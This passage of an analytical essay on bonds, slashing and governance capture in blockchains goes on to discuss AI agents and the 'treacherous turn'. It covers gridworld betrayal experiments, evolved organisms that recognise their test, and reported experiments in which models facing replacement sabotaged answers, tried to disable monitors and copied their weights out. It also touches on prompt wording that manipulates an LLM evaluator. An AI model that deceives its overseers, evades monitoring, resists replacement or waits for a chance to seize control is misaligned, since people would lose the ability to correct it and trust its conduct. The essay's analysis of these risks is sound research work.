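It is also hard to tell when a halt has become an offense, because a transaction that has waited an hour might still go through in the next minute. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) addresses this by setting a deadline and defining a certificate of guilt for those who caused the ledger to miss it. The method works only if there is a limit on how often the network fails to deliver messages on time. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, nobody can reliably identify the guilty.

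According to *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a page on the project's website, validators with more than a third of the stake can stop blocks from becoming final by going offline together. A penalty called the inactivity leak then shrinks their stakes until they hold less than a third of the total and the others can finalize blocks again. The penalty requires no evidence of intent, so an honest validator with a broken connection loses coins too.

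### When the defendants control the verdict

Ethereum's page also states that an attacker can reverse final blocks only by destroying more than a third of all staked ether. Budish and colleagues' results support this kind of claim only when the attacker is below a certain size and message delays are limited. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) examines what happens when a coalition is large enough to decide by itself which transactions the ledger accepts.

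A slashing penalty is itself a transaction, so it takes effect only when validators finalize a block that contains it. Where two-thirds of the votes are enough to finalize a block, a coalition with slightly more than two-thirds of the stake could leave the penalty out until its members have withdrawn their stakes. In Chung and Liu-Zhang's words, "the enforcer is the defendant." The two-thirds threshold fits the limit that Budish and colleagues found.

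In Chung and Liu-Zhang's model, validators can find out whether enough others would join a coalition before anyone does anything punishable. If too few are willing, they drop the plan and lose nothing; otherwise, the coalition already has the power to block the penalty by the time it commits an offense. Rewarding informers doesn't prevent this, and neither does a broader list of offenses, as long as the rules never punish an honest validator. Defenders of slashing argue that a large coalition would never form because the first validator to try assembling one would lose its stake. Their argument assumes that validators can test one another's willingness only by signing contradictory votes.

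Joining the attack is worthwhile for any gain above zero, whatever the size of the stake, so a validator with a million dollars staked would join for one dollar. This is the s = 1 case of the bond formula, where only continuation value can deter, and Chung and Liu-Zhang's validators have none.

Real validators can lose more than their stake. They earn rewards for as long as the ledger is in use, and they own coins whose price might fall. Chung and Liu-Zhang leave the price out of their model. If a coalition owns two-thirds of $100 billion in staked coins, a 10 percent fall before its members can sell would cost them almost $7 billion, far more than many frauds could bring in. This would restrain a single owner of all those coins, but it would restrain thousands of separate owners less, since each might expect the price to fall whether or not it joined, as with bribes.

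Their result also describes one possible outcome without predicting it. A validator that expects nobody else to join gains nothing by joining, so general honesty can also last. Chung and Liu-Zhang call their construction idealized and accept that slashing may still be useful against carelessness. They also exclude penalties from outside the voting system, such as a court order or a decision by users to split the ledger and continue without the attackers. They object to treating the total stake as a measure of security when the attackers may control whether anyone can take it.

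### Ethereum's slashing record

Small offenders don't control the verdict, so slashing should catch them reliably. He and Li tested this with data from Beaconcha.in, a website for looking up Ethereum activity. They covered the first eight months (December 2020 to August 2021) of the Beacon Chain, the proof-of-stake ledger that Ethereum ran alongside its old system before the switch. Validators had been penalized for 144 voting violations in that period. He and Li found another 478 apparent violations (404 double votes and 74 surround votes) that had gone unpunished. More than 75 percent of the offenders seemed to have escaped punishment.

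All the violations by validators proposing blocks had led to penalties. He and Li suggested that voting violations were easier to miss because there are many more votes than proposals, and because validators have little reason to search each other's votes. Searching takes a lot of disk space and earns little money. But He and Li also warned in their draft that the website might have a bug, which they were still investigating.

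The warning was justified. A developer who worked with Lighthouse, one of the programs that validators run, posted a reply also titled *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*. He checked one of the alleged offenders against his own copy of the ledger. The website Beaconcha.in listed two conflicting votes by validator 5942, but his copy contained only one of them. For the block with the missing vote, the website gave a count of 48 groups of votes but displayed 128. Further investigation traced all the apparent missed violations to errors on the website. The 75 percent figure is therefore not evidence that Ethereum lets offenders escape, but it shows how easily a monitor that relies on one source can go wrong.

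In September 2024, MigaLabs, a research group that indexes Ethereum data, put the total number of slashed validators at 438, after finding that Beaconcha.in had counted two of them twice. By June 2026, the *Slashings* page run by Rated, a company that rates validators, listed 573. The penalties came to about 0.001 percent of all staked ether.

Most of these cases look like accidents. Chung and Liu-Zhang mention a common one, in which an operator runs the same validator on two machines and both vote. Ethereum penalized about 40 validators on September 10, 2025. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* linked most of them to a single operator, Ankr, and put the loss for one validator at 0.3 ether, then worth about $1,300. That is less than 1 percent of a 32-ether stake. Ethereum deliberately keeps penalties for isolated mistakes small but, as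 eth2book.info's *Slashing* explains, makes them severe when many validators commit offenses within a short time.

This record suggests that c, the chance of collecting from an ordinary offender in the bond formulas, is high. It can't be used to estimate s for a coalition that sets out to block the penalty. The largest incident Rated lists involved 77 validators, who had about $11 million at stake, assuming the minimum of 32 ether each and the September 2025 price. By comparison, a third of all staked ether is worth around $33 billion.

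## What happened when attackers captured the body meant to punish them?

Ethereum's software can slash a validator without human judgment, because two contradictory signatures prove the offense. Most broken promises leave no such proof. Software alone can't verify whether a builder finished a roof or two governments signed a treaty, so many blockchain projects leave such questions to people. Some hold a governance vote, in which holders of the project's tokens can change its rules or move its funds, usually with one vote per token. Others rely on an oracle, a service that reports facts about the outside world to the project's software. Whoever controls the vote or the oracle decides whether a fault occurred and where the money goes.

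In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2015) described two situations that produce the same record in such a system. In one, the true answer is B, and 80 percent report B while 20 percent lie. In the other, the true answer is A, but 80 percent have taken bribes to report B. Either way, the ledger shows 80 percent for B. A penalty for false reports therefore has to fall on the minority, even in the second case, where the minority is honest.

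### What control costs and what it is worth

Suppose ten AI agents each manage a $100 million fund, and each has posted a $50 million bond with the same custodian. People who hold the custodian's token judge thefts by vote, and the custodian follows the result. The tokens are worth $300 million in total, but the holders of only 40 percent usually vote. An attacker can therefore win any vote by buying slightly more than $120 million worth of tokens from people who don't vote.

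The attacker can sell the tokens again afterward, so control costs less than $120 million unless the tokens become worthless. If their price halves, it costs about $60 million. Call this net cost K. Capturing the vote is profitable when control costs less than the funds and bonds it commands:

K < F + nB,

where n is the number of bonds, B is the size of each, and F is any other money that the vote can move. Here the bonds alone come to $500 million. If the attempt has only a chance s of succeeding, the right-hand side becomes s(F + nB), and the attack is still profitable at even odds.

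Larger bonds make this problem worse unless the price of the tokens rises too. Doubling each bond to $100 million would give every agent a stronger reason not to rob its own investors, but it would also put $1 billion under the control of the same voters, making the custodian a better target.

One of the ten agents would calculate the value of capturing the enforcer a little differently from an outsider. An agent that serves honestly gets its own bond back anyway, so capture gains it the other nine bonds and the fund it manages, minus the $20 million in future fees it gives up, for a total of $530 million. Once its investors have caught it stealing, it loses its own bond and its fees unless it can stop the forfeiture, so control is worth $600 million. An agent therefore has the most to gain from attacking the enforcer after being caught.

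*DAO governance attacks, and how to avoid them*, published by the venture capital firm a16z crypto, uses a similar test. (A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a project that its token holders run by voting.) It counts a project as secure if an attacker would lose money. Designers can reduce what an attack is worth, make votes more expensive to acquire, or make them harder to use. For example, a vote that can change only the interest rate on loans is worth much less to a thief than one that can empty the treasury. A project can also give token holders benefits that an attacker has no use for, such as invitations to events. This raises the price at which holders will sell their tokens without making control worth more to the attacker.

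These measures have limits. A successful project usually has more money to steal. And as a16z crypto points out, a market can't separate buyers who want to help a project from those who want to rob it, because both will pay a high price for many tokens. A patient attacker can also spread purchases over many anonymous accounts and leave them inactive for months, which makes ownership look healthily dispersed to everyone else.

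### Borrowed votes

An attacker who borrows votes doesn't need the capital to buy them. If the custodian's attacker borrows $120 million of tokens for two weeks at 10 percent a year, the interest is about $460,000. Borrowing also protects the attacker from a fall in the price. A buyer's tokens lose value because of the attack, but a borrower only has to return the same number of tokens, and can buy them cheaply if the price has crashed. A borrower therefore has no investment in the system to discourage an attack.

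An ordinary lender would want collateral, but a flash loan needs none because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the software cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. The lender therefore runs almost no risk and can offer enormous sums to strangers. One large lender charged a fee of 0.09 percent in 2022, or $900,000 on a loan of $1 billion.

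A failed attempt costs even less, because cancelling the transaction also cancels the lender's fee. The attacker pays only a small network fee. An anonymous attacker who has posted no bond therefore has reason to try even when success is unlikely.

This is roughly what happened to Beanstalk, a project that issued a coin meant to stay at one dollar. Its rules allowed a two-thirds majority to pass an emergency proposal after one day. In April 2022, someone submitted a proposal to send Beanstalk's reserves to an outside account. A day later, the same person borrowed about $1 billion in various coins, used them to obtain more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal and repaid the loans. According to a16z crypto, the vote took place within a single block and cost Beanstalk $182 million. Nobody had time to react to the vote, although the proposal had been public for a day.

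The attacker kept about $76 million by most estimates, much less than the $182 million loss, because part of that loss was in Beanstalk's own coin, which became almost worthless. That was still many times the likely cost of the loans. The developers offered to let the attacker keep a tenth of the money in exchange for returning the rest, but got nothing back. Beanstalk reopened that August under a committee whose members had to approve changes jointly. Nobody seems to have publicly identified the attacker.

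A project can block flash-loan attacks by counting only votes held before a proposal appeared. Longer delays also give honest voters time to respond. But an attacker who can mislead existing voters may not need to acquire votes.

In May 2023, an attacker took control of the governance of Tornado Cash, a service that mixes its users' coins to hide where they came from. Token holders approved a proposal that seemed to repeat an earlier, harmless one but contained an undisclosed provision letting its author create 1.2 million votes. There were only about 700,000 legitimate votes, so the attacker could now win any vote. The attacker withdrew tokens that other people had locked up to vote, and sold some of them for several hundred thousand dollars.

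The main pools of users' coins were safe because no one could change the software that held them, even by unanimous vote. F was therefore small compared with what Tornado Cash held. The other token holders could not have forced the attacker to give up control, but within about a week the attacker submitted another proposal to give the votes back, and it passed. The motive is unclear, but the attacker still had tokens to sell and may have wanted to reverse the sharp drop in their price after the takeover.

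### Voting on one's own punishment

In the Mango Markets case, the attacker first took the money and then tried to win the vote on what should happen to him. Mango was an exchange on the Solana blockchain where users could borrow against their holdings. As DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* recounts, Eisenberg traded with himself in October 2022 to drive up the price of Mango's token. He then borrowed about $110 million against the inflated position. He did not need to corrupt the oracle that supplied the token's price to Mango, because the price really had risen, if only briefly.

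Mango's token holders controlled a treasury that could cover some of the losses. Eisenberg, who hadn't yet revealed his identity, proposed that they use about $70 million of it to repay depositors, and offered to return part of what he had taken if they did. Everyone who voted in favor would also agree not to seek a criminal investigation or freeze his funds. He cast more than 30 million votes for the proposal, using tokens he had obtained from the exchange. For a while these were almost all the votes in favor, but the proposal failed because it didn't get the number required.

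A revised proposal passed a few days later. Eisenberg returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million, and the token holders again promised not to pursue him. This was closer to a ransom than to a capture of the vote, since other people's votes decided it. The token holders let him keep about two-fifths of the money to get the rest back because they couldn't recover it by passing a resolution against him.

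The token holders could give up their own claims, but they couldn't bind the American government. The authorities arrested Eisenberg in December 2022, and in April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Mango Labs, a company that had helped develop the exchange, had meanwhile sued him for the remaining $47 million, arguing that he had obtained the settlement through duress. After the conviction, outside law seemed to have held Eisenberg to account, which Mango's own enforcer had failed to do.

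### Could the courts punish him instead?

Eisenberg's convictions lasted thirteen months. On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian set all three aside in a 35-page opinion, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that the judge acquitted Eisenberg of one charge and vacated the convictions on the other two, leaving prosecutors to decide whether to retry him on those.

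The judge vacated the two charges of commodities fraud and manipulation because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, since Eisenberg had carried out his trades from Puerto Rico. Eisenberg could not defend manipulating prices on other exchanges by pointing to what Mango's software allowed. According to Law360's *3 rulings show hurdles to proving market manipulation fraud* (2025), the court judged his trading on those exchanges by its effect on the broader market.

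Wire fraud, the charge that ended in an acquittal, requires a false statement. Prosecutors argued that Eisenberg had made one by pressing a button marked "borrow" with no intention of repaying. The judge disagreed because Mango had no terms of service and, in his view, nothing presented at the trial showed that users had to repay what they borrowed. Prosecutors also argued that Eisenberg had misrepresented the value of his collateral, but the judge answered that the software had measured that value itself.

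The government appealed. According to DL News, it argued in a brief filed on December 22, 2025 that the word "borrow" already implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. It also argued that Mango's software was ordinary, because banks use programs to approve loans too, and people could change or pause Mango's program, as they did after the attack. The user guide argument seems the strongest, because it answers the judge's claim that nobody had told users of any obligation. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. Eisenberg is serving a four-year sentence for an unrelated crime.

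Another judge in the same court has since reasoned along similar lines. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had used an Ethereum validator to take about $25 million from automated traders in 12 seconds. Their first trial had ended with a deadlocked jury. Clarke compared the case with Eisenberg's and found that the brothers had made no material misrepresentation. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use." She ruled only on the charges before her and left open whether the brothers' conduct was moral or broke some other law.

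Thefts from blockchain projects can still lead to convictions. In autumn 2026, a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a security consultant of fraud and money laundering over the theft of more than $53 million from another exchange, as Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports. But the two acquittals suggest that a wire fraud charge may fail if the defendant told no lies and the project had no promises in writing. Such a charge might therefore fail against someone who openly buys enough votes to pass a proposal paying himself, although prosecutors could try other charges.

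Investors who want the courts as a second enforcer should make the agent or its owner sign terms that say what the bond is for, what counts as defection and who must repay the money. Mango had no such terms, only a user guide and a button. Written terms don't help, though, if nobody can find the attacker. Eisenberg announced publicly that he was behind the trades, but the person who emptied Beanstalk did not come forward.

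### Bribing the voters who decide what is true

Oracles often settle disputes by a vote. In the basic scheme, called SchellingCoin, voters put down a deposit and choose between two answers. Those who vote with the majority share a fee, and the others get nothing. Voters are meant to report the truth because they expect the others to do the same. But a voter who expects everyone else to lie earns more by lying too.

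An attacker can exploit this with a bribe they may never have to pay. Let P be the reward for voting with the majority. In a "P + epsilon" bribe, the attacker promises P plus a small extra amount, epsilon, to anyone who votes for the false answer and ends up in the minority. The table shows what one voter earns when P is $10 and epsilon is $1.

| One voter's choice | Most others vote for the truth | Most others vote for the lie |
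|---|---|---|
| Truth | $10 | $0 |
| Lie, without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| Lie, with the bribe on offer | $11 | $10 |

Without the bribe, a voter does best by voting with the others. With the bribe, lying pays $1 more than honesty if the others are honest and $10 more if they lie. A voter who cares only about money therefore lies without needing to predict the others' votes. If all the voters do this, the lie wins, the oracle pays each of them the ordinary $10 reward, and the attacker owes nothing.

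The attacker still needs enough money to make the promise believable. With 1,001 voters, the lie can get at most 500 votes and still lose, so $5,500 covers the worst case. In the capture condition, K is zero if the plan works and at most $5,500 if it fails, no matter how much money depends on the answer.

Larger penalties for the minority make the bribe more expensive. Buterin mentions Paul Sztorc's refinement, in which minority voters lose more of their coins the closer the vote is, and lose everything at 51 to 49. If each voter has $1,000 at stake, the attacker must promise each one up to $1,011 and needs about $505,500. That would deter many people from attacking a small market. But the attacker still pays nothing if the bribe succeeds, and the heavier penalty also makes honesty riskier for a voter when the others seem likely to lie.

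The argument assumes that voters believe the offer and care only about the payments in the table, but some may refuse on principle. If 601 of the 1,001 voters tell the truth regardless, the attacker pays the other 400 a total of $4,400 and loses the vote. Voters who own a lot of the oracle's tokens also have a reason to protect its reputation, and people who stand to lose from the lie could offer their own bribe.

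An oracle voter who takes the bribe leaves no proof, unlike a validator who signs contradictory votes. In Buterin's example, if the voters report that the temperature in San Francisco is four billion degrees, nothing in their signatures shows that they are lying.

### Polymarket's disputed answers

Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, uses an oracle called UMA to settle many of its bets. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. Anyone who disagrees can post a bond too, and if the dispute continues, people who have staked UMA's token vote, with more votes for larger stakes. The vote decides who wins the bets and who loses a bond. Voters on the losing side forfeit a small part of their stake.

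In March 2025, UMA's voters had to decide whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. People had traded about $7 million on the question on Polymarket. The voters settled the market as "yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until the end of April. Press reports said that one large holder had cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds, saying the market had not malfunctioned.

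Many of the losing bettors called this an attack. An attack would have cost little, because the large holder kept the tokens and risked only a fall in their price. But the holder had only a quarter of the votes, not a majority, and nobody has shown publicly that it had bet on "yes". Some observers instead blamed UMA's regular voters, saying they had voted with the expected majority to avoid a penalty. If so, the voters' incentives produced a false answer without any bribe, as in the second row of the table.

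A larger dispute that summer was harder to judge. People had traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. At a NATO summit in June, he wore a dark jacket and matching trousers, which several news organizations called a suit. UMA's voters decided that it wasn't one. Even honest voters might have disagreed, so an attacker could pass off a bought verdict as a sincere one. The case is therefore weak evidence of capture, but it shows why bonds should depend on facts that are easy to check. In August 2025, UMA restricted who could propose answers for Polymarket. This should reduce careless proposals, but it left the final decision with the same token holders.

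### Evaluators for AI agents

AI agents that hire one another need somebody to decide whether the work is good enough. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for such contracts on Ethereum. A client puts the payment in escrow, where software holds it until the job is over. A provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client.

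An attacker who captures the evaluator controls its verdict, and the software would carry out a false verdict exactly as it would a true one. A dishonest provider could collect payment for work it never did, and a dishonest client could take finished work and get its money back. If the dishonest provider had posted a bond that depended on the same verdict, it would keep that too.

A bribe may be enough to capture an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator with no stake of its own expects $30,000 in future fees, and a provider has submitted worthless work on a $100,000 job. The provider can offer $40,000 for a favorable verdict. Even if everyone finds out and the evaluator never works again, the evaluator comes out $10,000 ahead, and the provider keeps $60,000 for worthless work. To rule out any such bargain on this job, the evaluator would need at least $70,000 of its own at stake in addition to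 its future fees, and someone else would have to judge whether it should forfeit that stake.

The provider might also own the evaluator. Gatta and colleagues warn that where identities are easy to create, the same person may run several agents and use them to coordinate ratings and feedback. A client who picks an evaluator for its long record of favorable reviews could be picking the provider under another name. In that case, K is only the cost of building the false record, and the provider can spread that cost over many jobs.

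If the evaluator is a language model, a provider may also find wording that gets it to approve bad work. One small job wouldn't justify much effort to find it, but if the same model judges 10,000 open jobs worth $200 each, wording that works on all of them is worth $2 million. Clients can reduce that sum by spreading jobs across evaluators that don't all run on the same model. The investors in the $100 million fund would do better to choose an evaluator that the agent can't pay, impersonate or replace, and to keep the bond where no single verdict can release it.

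## Why might an AI cooperate only until it can no longer be punished?

An outsider who borrows enough votes to capture an enforcer may have no record to check, but an AI agent that manages money may attack once it expects to win, even if its record is long and spotless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes this "treacherous turn" in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

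### What the argument assumes

Bostrom imagines a future in which driverless trucks and military drones have fewer accidents as they get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. It behaves better as it gets smarter, so they release it, and it turns on them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his book, describes this "treacherous turn" as Bostrom's reply to an obvious criticism of his argument that superintelligent AI would be disastrous by default.

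The story depends on four premises. One is that the AI's goals conflict with those of the people who control it, so it would gain by getting rid of their control. In the bond formula, this gain is the prize, W. The conflict need not exist from the start. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money, but eventually the AI works out that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do it more reliably.

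The AI must also know that people can shut it down or retrain it. Otherwise it will pursue its goals openly, and people will stop it. It must also foresee that behaving well now preserves a better opportunity later, and care enough about that opportunity to wait.

Finally, the AI must expect to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no opponent can stop or punish it. An AI that expects to stay weak has no reason to wait for a chance to defect unpunished.

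If all four premises hold, the same goals lead the AI to cooperate at first and attack later. While its chance of success, s, is low, the AI has more to lose than to gain by attacking. Once it has a decisive strategic advantage, s is close to 1, and only the continuation value, V, can still deter it. The AI may attack earlier, since the expected gain can exceed the expected loss well before success is certain, especially if it expects its owners to replace it soon.

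Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly, because an AI might not mind being shut down if it expected the engineers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way that led them to trust the next system more. Threatening to shut down such an AI would not deter it, because a bond works only if losing it sets back the AI's goals.

### What a clean record is worth

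Suppose the investors in the $100 million fund think there is a 20 percent chance that their agent would rob them if it could do so safely. They hold a bond large enough to deter it for now. A loyal agent has a 99 percent chance of getting through ten years without an incident, because it might make an honest mistake. A disloyal one has a 95 percent chance, because it might also misjudge an opportunity to steal. After ten clean years, the probability that the agent is disloyal has fallen from 20 percent to about 19 percent.

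Now suppose the agent passes up a theft that it believed nobody could punish. If every loyal agent would do the same but only one disloyal agent in ten would, the probability of disloyalty falls to about 2 percent. The investors learn far more from that single decision than from ten years of honesty under threat of forfeiture. A bigger bond makes the agent's honesty more likely but less informative, because it gives loyal and disloyal agents the same reason to behave well.

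### Shopkeepers, arrows and digital organisms

*A toy model of the treacherous turn* (Armstrong, 2016) uses characters from the Legend of Zelda video games to describe the problem without words like "consciousness" or "intention". Link is an AI whose goal is to get hearts. A shopkeeper wants crystals, and uses a machine to give Link a heart for each one he delivers. Link could get unlimited hearts by operating the machine himself, so the shopkeeper surrounds it with ice and keeps a button that kills Link and resets him with a large penalty. But some crystals are also behind ice. Link needs a bow to reach them, and its arrows can kill the shopkeeper.

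The ice and the button stop Link from simply walking over to the machine, so the only effective way for him to get the most hearts is to kill the shopkeeper first. These precautions make misbehavior harder, but also more violent when it happens.

For Link to attack successfully, he must be able to beat the shopkeeper, know that he can, and want to. The shopkeeper must not realize any of this, and Link must know that the shopkeeper doesn't. Armstrong suggests how selection could produce this situation. Suppose the shopkeeper copies the versions of Link that bring the most crystals and resets any that seem badly behaved. If being rude to other characters brings in crystals faster, the most successful versions will be rude in ways the shopkeeper can't see. Once Link has the means to hide small faults, he can use them to hide dangerous goals too.

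Armstrong reasoned this through but didn't simulate it, and he assumed that Link would eventually become powerful enough to win. His model therefore shows that a turn could happen even if the AI didn't initially want to deceive anyone, but it can't show how likely that is. He also points out that a small grid makes control look too easy, because the shopkeeper could forbid Link to bring the bow within range.

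*A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* (Trazzi, 2018) turns the idea into a program, with an AI agent called Link. Each game lasts 200 steps. For the first 100, Link's arrows kill the shopkeeper half the time, and he loses 10 points for each failed shot. After that, he has a better bow that never fails. Shooting with the first bow loses Link five points on average and can gain him at most one heart, worth one point, because the map resets after each heart. After 2,000 games, Link had learned to deliver crystals in the first half and kill the shopkeeper in the second.

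This matches the bond formula, with s rising from one half to 1 in the middle of the game. But Link learned this by trying both kinds of behavior thousands of times in front of the shopkeeper. One reader objected that a real treacherous turn has to work the first time, and another suggested thinking of the earlier games as rehearsals in Link's mind. Trazzi acknowledged that Link did not form a picture of the shopkeeper's thinking or hide his intentions.

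The result was also fragile. Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Trazzi's agent had memorized one sequence of moves and failed completely if it started from a different square. They varied the layout, made killing the shopkeeper more rewarding, and trained neural networks on the game. Once the networks had learned to deliver crystals, they stopped exploring other actions and never discovered the attack.

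Ashcraft and colleagues then deliberately trained networks to betray, using three methods. In 75 to 89 percent of the games in which these networks received the better bow partway through, they shot the shopkeeper only after receiving it. Neural networks can therefore learn to betray on cue, but in this game they did so only when the researchers taught them to. An agent that learns only from rewards it has received won't discover a betrayal it never tries. Bostrom's premise of foresight is therefore harder for small networks to satisfy than for an AI that knows a great deal about the world and can work out what would happen.

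A well-known case from artificial evolution involved no foresight. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the organism's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test environment and stop copying themselves there. When Ofria randomized the test so that they couldn't recognize it, they evolved to copy themselves faster only some of the time, so some of them still passed.

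Selection alone made these organisms' behavior under test a bad guide to their behavior elsewhere, even though nobody designed them to cheat and they had no plans or beliefs. They escaped detection but gained no power over the test itself. In the bond formulas, this means they lowered c, the chance of collection from an ordinary offender, and left s at zero.

### An AI with nothing to lose

Bostrom's AI attacks because it has become strong, but Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a Virginia Law Review article, that a weaker AI might attack because it has nothing to lose. The law treats AI systems as property. If an AI spends computing power on goals its owner doesn't share, the owner has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts will side with the owner. Threatening the AI with further punishment achieves little because it already expects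 to be deleted or retrained.

The model is a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Attacking means trying to disempower the other player permanently. Human attacks include shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The order of the payoffs makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, whatever their exact values, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. In the bond formula, B and V are both zero, so any chance of success makes an attack worthwhile.

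Humans and an AI can't secure peace by signing a contract not to attack, because if the AI broke it and won, there would be no working court in which to sue. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue when harmed. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, and a court could enforce that bargain because it would still exist after a breach. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 that a surprise attack would bring.

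This count depends on the questionable assumption that an attacker's total payoff is 5,000 no matter how many trades came before. An AI that attacked after 1,000 trades would then lose the 3,000 it had already earned, even if it won. A war might destroy some of that wealth, but the winner would probably keep much of it. If so, past trades don't deter an attack, and the AI will compare what it would gain by attacking only with what it would gain from future trades.

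The total value of those future trades is limited if the AI prefers to have things sooner. Salib and Goldstein leave this preference out and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one trade a week forever is worth only about 3,200 today, so no number of weekly trades would match the 5,000. One trade a day would be worth about 22,400, which is more than enough. Trade can keep the peace if it is valuable and frequent enough relative to what an attacker could seize.

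Salib and Goldstein claim that rights would give AIs something to lose, which would make fines and other penalties possible. Judging by the formula, the prospect of losing future trade would deter an AI from defecting more than the prospect of losing property, because an AI that defeats the courts keeps its money but loses its trading partners.

Even with trade, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting AIs rights early, while people can still control them without doing so. People would be giving something up by sharing the gains at that stage, which would make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

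### Low, moderate and high power

The proposal covers only some possible AIs. Salib and Goldstein call an AI low-power if people can reliably control it no matter how much its interests conflict with theirs. Moderate-power AIs are roughly as capable as humans, give or take a wide margin. They have some chance of escaping control but would take a serious risk by trying. High-power AIs could reliably defeat humanity.

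Rights make little difference to a low-power AI, since it poses no large threat. Salib and Goldstein exclude high-power AIs because such systems would have nothing to fear from war or gain from trade. They write that if the first AI people consider for rights is already that strong, "We are dead either way." For a high-power AI, s is close to 1 and V is close to zero, so no bond or contract can make cooperation the better choice.

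They expect fewer AIs to reach this level than one might think, because a very capable AI could still gain by hiring people. They compare it to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She is better off paying an accountant $300 to do them, even if the accountant takes a full hour, because she can earn $500 in the half hour she saves. Unlike the lawyer, though, an AI can copy itself to do the extra work. Trade could also fail if people need energy that the AI would rather use itself.

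Wealth could turn a moderate-power AI into a high-power one. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that an agent may prefer trade while it is weak and switch to force once force gets it more. A long history of honest contracts would then be the kind of clean record Bostrom warned about. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, with penalties based on how much power an AI gained from the violation. A court would have to impose these penalties early, while it could still collect them.

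### Does "low power" describe current AI?

Salib and Goldstein put current AI in the low-power group. Their example is GPT-4, which people could switch off at once but which was an old model by 2026. Their article also gives reason to doubt that the label fits newer models. It reports that in April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

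The article also describes experiments in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. To avoid being replaced, models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the mechanisms monitoring them, and copied what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside servers.

None of this shows that an AI could hold out against a determined government, so current models are probably still far from high power. But an AI counts as low-power only if people can reliably control it, and a model skilled at breaking into computers would probably be harder to confine than GPT-4 was.

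The models in those experiments hid what they were doing, as an AI planning a treacherous turn would. But they acted while people could still stop them easily, whereas a patient AI would have waited.

An agent can also do serious damage without any plan to escape punishment. Suppose a model is told that a security test is a simulation, but a setup mistake connects it to the internet. If it ignores signs that its surroundings are real and openly breaks into a company's computers, it has been reckless rather than treacherous. A bond may not restrain such an agent, because it doesn't believe the penalty is real. The incident would be weak evidence about whether some other model was waiting for a better opportunity, since a model with that plan would have avoided drawing attention to itself.

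### Reasons to doubt that the turn will come

An AI that sees a chance to take control can't be certain the chance is real, and this doubt can deter even a disloyal AI. Suppose the fund manager would have a 90 percent chance of success against the real custodian, but thinks the opportunity is as likely to be a test staged by the investors as it is to be real. Its overall chance of success is then 45 percent, just low enough for a $50 million bond and $20 million of future fees to deter it.

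However, the doubt lasts only until the agent can tell a test from the real thing. Ofria's organisms evolved to do so without any intelligence, and a capable AI could wait for an opportunity too big for anyone to fake. Uncertainty can also do harm if an agent mistakes a real system for part of a test.

Power might also be spread among many AIs, so that none ever gains a decisive strategic advantage. AIs with different owners and goals could have good reason to stop one another, and an AI that needed allies would have to share the gains with them. Salib and Goldstein reply that the first human-level AI may be the only one that matters for a while, and that copies with identical goals could act together as one agent. Their reply is weaker if several companies build human-level AI at about the same time, because their AIs might have different goals.

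The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects an AI with bad values to reveal them before it is skilled enough to hide them, which he calls a "sordid stumble". One of Trazzi's readers thought that the gridworld supported Goertzel more than Bostrom, since Link misbehaved openly while he was learning. Salib and Goldstein mention a real case that fits Goertzel's view. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, released in 2023, soon openly threatened to hack into computer systems.

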